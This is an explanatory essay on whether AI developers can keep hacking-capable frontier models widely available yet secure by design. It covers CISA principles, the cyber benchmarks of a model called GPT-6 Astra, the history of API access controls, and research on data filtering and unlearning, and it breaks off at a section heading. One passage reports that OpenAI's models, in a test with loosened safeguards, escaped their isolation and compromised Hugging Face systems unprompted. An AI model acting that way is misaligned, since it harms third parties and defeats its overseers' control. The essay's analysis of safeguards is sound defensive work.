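# Can AI developers make models secure by design against use in cyber attacks while keeping them widely available?

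## What secure by design means for a model that can hack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of 2026 can write software, and a model that does this well can also find unnoticed mistakes in other people's programs and write code that uses them to break in. Developers want to sell these models to the general public without equipping criminals and hostile states. In software policy, "secure by design" means that the maker builds in protection and switches it on before a product ships. It is harder than the phrase suggests to say whether a developer can make a model secure in that sense against people who would use it for attacks.

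A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security, and an exploit is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into a working attack. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so even careful users have no patch to install.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models on their own or a cloud provider's computers. Customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers, so every request passes through machines that the developer controls. Most safeguards against misuse depend on that control, so they don't work on open-weight models, which anyone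 can download.

Hacking skill is dual use because someone who can find a weakness can either exploit it or patch it before an attacker exploits it, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.) For safety, a model's skill matters less than its uplift, which is how much it adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools already allow.

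How much uplift the same model output gives an attacker depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but finding it today gives the attacker nothing because every scanner already detects it.

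### A principle for makers of software

On 13 April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies complained that technology makers had long fixed vulnerabilities only after customers had installed the product, leaving them to apply the patches at their own expense. The agencies wanted makers to carry more of that burden.

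Under one definition, a product is secure by design when it is built in a way that "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to get into devices, data and connected infrastructure. The maker should work out the likely threats during development, design in several layers of defence, and accept costs that the customer never sees. The standard example is a move to memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a family of common errors. Secure by design also includes being secure by default, which means that the protections come switched on at no extra charge, like the seatbelts in a new car.

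CISA (2023) announced a fuller edition of *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* that October, with makers of AI systems and models added to the intended readers. It expands on three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable, and lead from the top. The agencies also make a small proposal that matters for AI. Software often comes with a "hardening guide", a list of settings that the customer should change to be safe. The agencies would instead have products start out safe and come with a "loosening guide", which explains the risk of relaxing each setting. More than 200 manufacturers have since signed a pledge to act on the principles, according to CISA's *Secure by Design* programme page.

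CISA staff had applied the idea to AI before the October edition. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software and that its makers owe customers the usual protections. For instance, a program that loads model files should guard against files that carry hostile code. In November CISA (2023) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released guidelines for secure AI development, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed.

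Nearly all of this work concerns resistance to attacks, such as stealing the weights, tampering with the training data, or breaking into the service to reach customers' files. The victim is the developer or its customer. Resistance to misuse is a different property. When someone misuses a model, it works as its developer intended, the user looks like any other customer, and the victim is a third party. Lai and Spring mention misuse but leave it for a later post.

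A developer can secure its systems well and still do badly at preventing misuse, since a ransomware gang could use a model hosted in a perfectly guarded data centre. Theft of the weights also makes misuse easier, because a stolen copy runs without the developer's checks. How widely a developer can offer a model that can hack depends mainly on resistance to misuse, so that is what "secure by design" means from here on.

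### Where the comparison with ordinary software strains

CISA says secure by design aims to reduce the number of exploitable flaws in a product before it reaches the market. When a maker removes a flaw such as a memory error, honest customers lose nothing they want, and engineers can check that the flaw is gone.

The hacking skill of a frontier model is not a flaw in this sense, and developers can't patch it, because it is made up of skills that most users want and pay for. These are the skills of a good programmer: following what a program does line by line, guessing what its author overlooked, trying something, reading the error message and trying again. A developer who removed them would also take them away from the people who maintain software, and would probably end up with a worse programming tool.

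Other parts of the scheme also have to change for AI misuse. The agencies tell makers to own the security outcomes of their customers, which suits ordinary software because the customer is the one harmed. When a model is misused, the customer may be the attacker, and the developer is responsible for the security of people with whom it has no contract. The loosening guide has the same problem. CISA and its partners leave the decision to loosen security settings to the customer's senior executives, who weigh the danger to their own business. A criminal customer would loosen everything at once, so an AI developer has to make that decision itself and find out who is asking.

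Developers also can't be fully transparent about their safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, only summarizes the company's internal safeguards report because the full version contains details that attackers could use. The seatbelt comparison also makes safeguards seem less restrictive than they are. A seatbelt doesn't limit where a car can go, but a check that blocks exploit writing also blocks security teams that need exploits.

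A fair amount of the principle still applies to AI models, including safe defaults, layers of defence and the idea that the maker should bear the burden of security. A standard for models can also be as modest as the original. The agencies asked only for reasonable protection and acknowledged that secure-by-design products would still have vulnerabilities. The equivalent for a model would be that attackers gain little from it, even if some still get useful answers.

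### One request, two senders

Suppose a model receives, through an API, the source code of a library that reads image files and a request to find any place where the code could write outside the memory set aside for it. The sender is the library's maintainer, who will fix the error that afternoon and publish a new version.

Now suppose an intruder sends the same message. The library is open source, so he has the same files, and he knows that a hospital he wants to extort uses it. His message is identical to the maintainer's, and the correct answer is the same. The two cases differ in who sent the message, whether anyone authorised the work, and what the sender intends to do next, but none of this appears in the text.

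The sender can add them, but this helps very little, because an intruder can also write "I maintain this library". Anthropic reports from its experience with safeguards that gaining access by unexpected routes, raising one's privileges on a system and developing exploits are all part of an ordinary professional security test, and that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company's automated checks sort cyber requests into four classes by their potential for harm, but a class describes the usual sender of a request, so the maintainer and the intruder fall into the same one.

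Letting anyone use a model to look for flaws, but not to turn them into attacks, has some merit, though it would also deny defenders exploits they want. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits in its Claude Fable 5 model while trying to leave much of vulnerability finding open, because it reasons that defenders gain more than attackers do from knowing what needs fixing. But a long list of suspected flaws is of limited use until someone shows which of them an attacker could really use. Security teams show this with a proof-of-concept exploit, a minimal working demonstration, and OpenAI gives this reason for letting approved defenders produce them.

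The maintainer and the intruder are also an easy pair to tell apart, because their intentions differ so much. Other users fall between them, such as a consultant whom a company has hired to break into its network, a bug bounty hunter who works under a firm's published rules, and a student who takes apart the software on her own laptop without permission but with no bad intent. A patient intruder may also never send a suspicious message. OpenAI's threat model includes users who assemble a harmful project from individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts or products.

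### How well the models hack in 2026

This matters mainly because the models are capable hackers. In June 2026 officials of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for urgent action against AI that was about to boost offensive hacking, as Reuters reported in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026). Their joint statement warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the change as having already happened.

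Official warnings are not measurements, but OpenAI has published measurements for GPT-6 Astra. It is the first model that the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides what protection a dangerous capability requires. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervening.
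- It can devise a new attack strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish when a user supplies only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" here means well protected. The level below Critical is High, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces OpenAI's account of the difference in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). High capabilities significantly increase existing risks, and the developer must have safeguards in place before release. Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and they also require safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Other developers set different thresholds, but the Frontier Model Forum found that nearly all of them treat the discovery of zero-days as a major marker.

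OpenAI's first piece of evidence is ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets five attempts at each vulnerability and is given the source code, a short description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. Graders record how far it gets on a 16-step scale, where the last step is running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

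OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the flaws are historical and may have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 newer V8 flaws, all made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process.

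Memorization is less likely to explain the results on Sandbox Bench, because all but one of the vulnerabilities involved were zero-days. A sandbox keeps a program from touching the rest of a computer, and the test's 22 targets resemble components that OpenAI uses in its own systems. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. The table also shows results from three other tests for which OpenAI gives figures for both models. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran two of those three.

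| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break components that isolate programs | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long offensive operations | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

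The expert-led tests are probably the most relevant to the Critical rating, because they used real, widely deployed software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists could intervene to keep the tests safe and to validate results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra found several zero-days in a browser and after 29 hours had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The specialists then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, the version ordinary people use. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. Astra also needed less than 12 hours to produce an exploit that attacked the core of a hardened operating system and gave an ordinary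 user full control.

These results are striking, and a little hard to reconcile with Irregular's. On FrontierCyber, Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The targets and the time allowed may have differed, and the two groups may also mean different things by "hardened". In February, the Frontier Model Forum had pointed out that several companies' thresholds rely on such words without any agreement on what the best available security is. "Many" in OpenAI's definition is also vague, since the company describes two such targets in detail. The rating is therefore a cautious judgement. OpenAI adds that its tests give a lower bound on what a model could do with better tools or more time, though contamination like ExploitBench's inflates scores.

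The public does not get this version of the model. OpenAI states that the Astra benchmark results in *Path to Astra* reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a tier with looser safeguards for approved defenders, and "not the default production configuration". In a separate test of proof-of-concept exploit creation, Astra completed 92 per cent of the tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4 per cent with the default safeguards. The default safeguards are also meant to stop anyone outside the trusted programme from doing large-scale vulnerability research or chaining exploits, which is roughly what the browser test involved. The benchmark results therefore show what is at stake if the safeguards fail, which is much more than an ordinary customer can normally obtain.

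A model that can hack could also cause harm without anyone misusing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company's own models, running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity test, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate risk from misuse and monitors for it separately. Checking customers does not protect against this risk, because a model can act without authorisation even when no customer is malicious.

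### Where design can act

A developer who wants maintainers to have this skill but not intruders can change the model itself, add safeguards around it, or control which customers get access. The Frontier Model Forum's list of safeguards falls into roughly these three groups, apart from the measures that are up to governments and the rest of society.

A developer can try to build protection into a model's weights by removing dangerous knowledge or training the model to decline certain requests. But unless the developer also gives the model some information about the account, it must treat a maintainer and an intruder who send the same request alike. OpenAI provides such information to a limited extent with Astra, which declines a broader range of security work for accounts that the company considers high-risk.

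The developer can run classifiers around the model, which are separate automated checks that label requests, answers or the model's internal activity as allowed or harmful. It can also monitor an account over time, since an hour of increasingly specific questions about exploits reveals more than any single question. The developer is still inferring intent from behaviour, though, and honest penetration testers behave much like attackers.

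At admission, the developer can ask who the customer is and what work they have authority to do, then grant looser safeguards or a stronger model to those who pass vetting. This is the stage where the developer can most directly use facts that distinguish a maintainer from an intruder, but vetting is imperfect. The Forum warns that applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers and legitimate organisations have disloyal insiders, while a small team with honest purposes may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements and so lose access to the tools it needs.

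## From hand-approved customers to open sign-up, 2019 to 2025

AI developers tried controlling who could use their models long before the models could hack. OpenAI approved its first API customers by hand in 2020, began letting most developers sign up without approval in 2021, and stopped reviewing customers' products in 2022. Its main worry in those years was disinformation and spam, which helps explain the rules.

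### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Research groups commonly posted trained models online for anyone to download, but OpenAI withheld the full model and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing as the misuses the company feared, but did not include breaking into computers.

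OpenAI then released the model in stages to give people time to study each version before a larger one came out. It published the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four universities examined the larger versions. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that small difference made the company more willing to publish the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

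OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" by November, but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. That caveat matters because people ran the released versions on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. It also couldn't take those versions back. Staged release let OpenAI choose when to publish each version, but the delay was bound to be short. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

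### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI offered it through an API without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for its research, including safety work. Few organisations could afford to run such large models, so an API would make them accessible to small businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the API, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications turn up later.

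Only the last reason concerns security. OpenAI couldn't predict what people would do with the model, so it preferred to start with few customers and admit more over time. It is hard to say how much this influenced the decision, since the other two reasons for choosing an API would have applied even to a harmless model.

A developer who wanted to use GPT-3 first applied with a product idea, which could be rough, and joined a waiting list. In the developer's guide *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, Garg advised people to apply early because the finished product didn't have to match the application exactly. Once admitted, developers could experiment with the model and test an app in-house with up to five users, or more if OpenAI agreed.

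The developer needed a second approval to launch the app. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the company supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the app was, who would use it, and how the developer would deal with misuse. Some uses were almost always acceptable, such as extracting keywords from a passage. OpenAI refused others, such as spam, and decided the rest case by case. It also required safety measures before launch, which could include limits on how fast each person could send requests, checks on users, or approval of the output by a person. Adding a feature to an approved app required another review.

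After launch, OpenAI monitored for signs of misuse and could cut off access. It also built a content filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. According to *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), OpenAI set the filter to err on the side of caution, which meant more false positives (harmless material that a safeguard flags or blocks). By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform.

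### What a reviewer could learn

The review form asked for contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, a description of the use and plans for growth, according to the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021). Garg adds that developers had to state the longest input and output they would allow and explain how they would spot unusual activity by a particular user.

A reviewer could learn from this who claimed to be behind an app and what it was supposed to do. The most useful detail was probably how much freedom the app gave its users. A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions is of little use to a propagandist, and a reviewer can see that from the design without guessing at anyone's motives. OpenAI could later compare the app's requests with what the developer had promised.

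The reviewer could not tell whether the applicant was honest, what the app would do after the demonstration, or what its users would type. A more serious gap for preventing cyber attacks was that the second review covered only people who wanted to launch an app. Someone who wanted harmful output for his own use could stay in the experimental stage, where he had to get past only the waiting list and the monitoring. Intruders are usually in that position, because they need the model's help but have no reason to offer an app to the public.

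### The waiting list ends

OpenAI removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021, allowing developers in supported countries to sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, citing models trained to follow instructions more closely, a free content filter for developers, and its ability to monitor for misuse and review apps before they went live. A model that follows instructions well is easier for an honest developer to keep on topic, but it also helps a dishonest one, so protection against misuse came mostly from monitoring and review.

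OpenAI published new content guidelines with the change. Malware was one of nine categories they prohibited, alongside others such as hate, harassment, spam and political content. It covered attempts to produce ransomware, viruses, programs that secretly record keystrokes, and anything else "intended to impose some level of harm". Using OpenAI's models to write malware was no longer a remote possibility, because the company had recently added Codex, a model that turned plain English into code.

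Developers still needed approval to run an app at production scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios that the company had found a "really, really low" rate of misuse. He thought it made sense to start while the stakes were low and build up the tools and staff to handle problems.

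OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the waiting list. Axios noted that doing so should help the company grow its business, and tens of thousands of developers would have been hard to get to know individually. Competition may have played a part, though OpenAI didn't mention it and the evidence is circumstantial. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft, which had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, had just launched its own service selling access to the model.

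Four months later OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had stopped hundreds of actors, many of them for misuse it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. The company had originally designed its rules and detection around risks such as political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It had also capped the length of answers to hinder long propaganda articles, but a pilot study showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI had thus predicted misuse rather poorly, which supports its decision to begin with an API whose rules it could revise.

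### The case for structured access

In January 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this way of releasing a model "structured access" and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane observed that a model is both information, which anyone with the file can copy and inspect, and a tool for practical tasks. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

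Shevlane argued against the alternative of publishing some information and withholding the rest. Someone who knows enough to use a dual-use technology for good generally knows enough to use it for harm, so no amount of disclosure permits only the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users couldn't use it at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A publisher also can't take information back or stop its recipients from passing it on. Shevlane classed GPT-2's staged release as this kind of selective disclosure. He added that holding back the larger sizes was an imprecise control, since the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

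Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Developers can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, to prevent a model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Shevlane thought a developer could apply both kinds to software running on a customer's own computer, but said this would be difficult and preferred cloud hosting, where the developer can monitor use and change the rules.

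He also addressed the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power, especially when they sell it for profit. One of his answers was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. Another was that open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. He also doubted that open release would favour the weak, comparing it to making handcuffs more widely available, which would mostly help the police.

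The first answer is the most important but was the least developed in practice. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists five revisions in 2022 alone. The company could adapt quickly, as Shevlane wanted, but it also decided by itself what thousands of businesses could build.

### OpenAI drops its approval step

Two of those revisions ended the review of apps. From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their apps but could launch them without waiting for an answer if they complied with the policies. OpenAI's registration form, which appears to date from this period, asked for a recording of less than two minutes and confirmation that the developer was sending an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI also ended registration and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

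OpenAI expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a statement that a user copied into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum. In another thread, *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer complained of waiting almost two months, then learned from another user that OpenAI had abolished the review a month before. Developers also had to build much of a product before they could demonstrate it, so a rejection could waste a lot of work.

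The claim about effectiveness is plausible, because monitoring shows what people actually do with a model, not just what they said they would do on a review form. OpenAI again credited better automated monitoring in its March 2023 post *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, but neither that post nor the changelog gives figures for how much misuse the old review had caught or the new monitoring missed. In Shevlane's terms, OpenAI had given up an up-front procedural control and was relying on software and on enforcement afterwards.

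### Anthropic and Microsoft take similar paths

Anthropic first tested its model Claude privately with chosen partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. In March 2023, it invited other businesses to request access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). Tens of thousands joined the waiting list (VentureBeat, *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude private alpha at open-source event*). A year later, when it launched the Claude 3 models, the company made its API generally available in 159 countries (AIwire, *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family*, 2024). To keep using the API after 16 May 2024, customers had to complete their account setup and buy credits (Anthropic, *Transitioning from the API private beta to general availability*).

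Microsoft kept its vetting longer. When it made its Azure OpenAI Service generally available in January 2023, it still required developers to apply and describe what they intended to build. *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* allowed customers to use the models only for purposes they had registered. Under a later policy, *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*, all Azure customers were normally eligible and had to submit a form only if they wanted to change the content filters or abuse monitoring.

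This last arrangement suits dual-use skills better than reviewing every customer or none. Ordinary customers get the standard protections without a review, and Microsoft reviews only the few who want riskier settings. The arrangement resembles the "loosening guide" that CISA and its partners proposed for ordinary software, except that the supplier decides who may loosen the settings.

### OpenAI asks for identity documents

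In April 2025 OpenAI brought back a check for organisations that wanted API access to its most advanced models. They had to provide a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. It also warned that not every organisation would qualify (Business Standard, 2025).

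The check takes a customer far less time than the 2020 review did, but it tells OpenAI less. Customers had to say on the old form what they were building. An identity document shows who is behind an account, but not what they intend to do or whether a client has authorised them to test its network. The check should still make it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under a new company name, and a criminal may hesitate to attach his real name to his requests. But he can also use someone else's document or recruit a person with a clean record.

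In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called verification a "baby step" and warned against a false sense of security. Some honest customers disliked it for other reasons. The developer who started the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* objected to handing over biometric data that a partner company might lose or sell, and to the 90-day limit, which is awkward for anyone who runs several organisations.

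### Does the reasoning of 2021 apply to models that can hack?

OpenAI opened sign-up for GPT-3 because it had seen little misuse, could detect more of it than before, and could change the rules if the decision turned out to be wrong. This argument was reasonable for a model that mostly wrote text, but each part of it is weaker for a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

The low rate of misuse of GPT-3 is poor evidence of how often later models will be misused. Criminals had little reason to use GPT-3 for intrusions because it would have given them little help, and OpenAI could count only the misuse it noticed. A model such as GPT-6 Astra offers them much more help, so its developer can't assume they will show as little interest.

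Cyber misuse is also harder to detect than spam or disinformation. Those usually require volume, which shows up in an account's traffic and which a developer can limit with quotas, but an intruder may need only one working exploit. The 2021 malware rule depends on what the software is "intended" to do, and a request for an exploit can read the same whether it comes from a security team or an attacker.

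Withdrawing a user's access to a model doesn't take back what they have already obtained from it. If OpenAI closed a spammer's account, that account stopped producing spam, but an intruder who loses his account keeps any exploit he got from the model. Shevlane's objection to publishing how-to information also applies to a model's answers, because nobody can recall an exploit and its owner can pass it on. Structured access keeps the model in the developer's hands, but if its outputs are dangerous, the developer has to stop them before they reach the user.

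In 2021 OpenAI also prohibited adult content altogether because its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". That ban did little harm to anyone's safety, but by the same standard OpenAI would have to prohibit a great deal of security research today, and defenders would lose a tool they badly want.

Welinder's argument for starting while the stakes were low holds up better. It justified opening GPT-3 to learn from mistakes that would do limited damage, and it implies more caution once a single mistake can do a lot of damage. OpenAI has since become more cautious with some models. In 2026, it requires separate approval for specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to its *Changelog*, while most customers still sign up without human review.

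## Changing the model itself: removing hacking skill and training refusals

Most customers now sign up without a human review, so it would help if the model itself were safe to give to anyone. A developer can try to build a model that is bad at hacking, or keep the skill and train the model to refuse requests for attacks. Where removing the skill works, it protects better than training refusals because no prompt can draw out an ability the model lacks, but it also deprives defenders of that ability.

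### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. To filter the data, a developer deletes text about an unwanted subject before pretraining starts.

In one of the most thorough public tests of data filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used quiz questions about harmless neighbouring facts to measure what the models had learned. A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a blocklist that another language model had drawn up from scientific texts. About 92 per cent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier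 then checked the rest and removed those it scored as dangerous. The two steps together used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full collection. A model could score 46 per cent on the quiz's four-option questions just by picking the longest answer, so they used a harder version that didn't let the model compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

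The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The test is also informative for hosted models, even though customers can't normally retrain them this way. If heavy retraining doesn't bring an ability back, the model probably never had it, so a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards) couldn't bring it out either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text, since the quiz and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

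Deleting whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use on frontier models.

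### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer collects text the model should forget and text it should retain. In a common method called RMU, further training pushes the model's internal activity on the "forget" text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on the "retain" text steady. The model then does badly on the unwanted subject and roughly as well as before on other subjects.

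However, the knowledge often remains in the model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several methods, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. The paper's own method works during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that were removed. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts correct answers, so a higher loss means less skill. All losses are relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text a model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

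| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Fine-tuning tokens to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The model that had gone through RMU scored worst on medicine, yet it recovered almost as fast as one with filtering alone. A bad score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the skill has gone. Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much training to undo as filtering did, but those 2.09 million tokens were still only about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood retraining for far longer, probably in part because a model can learn the general style of medical prose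 faster than specific facts. Every method also somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a more selective unlearning method that first locates the parts of a network that support a capability and then alters mainly those. The method preserved more of the model's other skills and slowed recovery of the removed capability, but strong enough retraining still brought part of it back.

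### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Researchers have tested unlearning on WMDP-Cyber, a quiz about offensive security. With the method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a model did much worse on the offensive questions but kept nearly all of its general computing knowledge. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) reports three methods that cut accuracy to between 24 and 30 per cent, where blind guessing gives 25. One of the three steers the model as it runs without changing its weights, and rewording the questions brought that method's accuracy back up to between 33 and 42 per cent.

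A quiz about hacking is a poor measure of whether a model can hack, though. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that training can give a model general skills that apply well beyond the examples it saw, so a model that stops answering questions about hacking may still have the skill. For example, a model could forget the name of every attack technique and still notice that a loop writes past the end of a buffer.

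O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but works badly for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Some hacking knowledge is precise, such as the tricks for getting round one browser's defences, but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which a model learns from tutorials, bug reports, patches and millions of working programs. A biology blocklist can include "pathogen", but a hacking blocklist that included "memory" or "pointer" would remove much of what a programmer needs to know. A model can also learn from stray fragments that remain in the data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

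Another result from the biology work suggests that filtering would be less effective against hacking. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Finding flaws is nearly always a similar open-book task, because the attacker supplies the source code, and a failed exploit returns an error message that helps with the next try. A model that hasn't memorized the relevant facts is therefore less handicapped than it would be in a closed-book exam. Frontier models also learn by practice. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which they try different strategies and learn from their mistakes, so a model could get better at attacking software without reading any text that a filter would remove.

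The result of *Deep Ignorance* therefore probably applies to the specialised parts of hacking but not to the general part. This is a guess based on small models and other subjects, but Anthropic has since released large models that provide a closer test.

### What happened when Anthropic held back cyber skill

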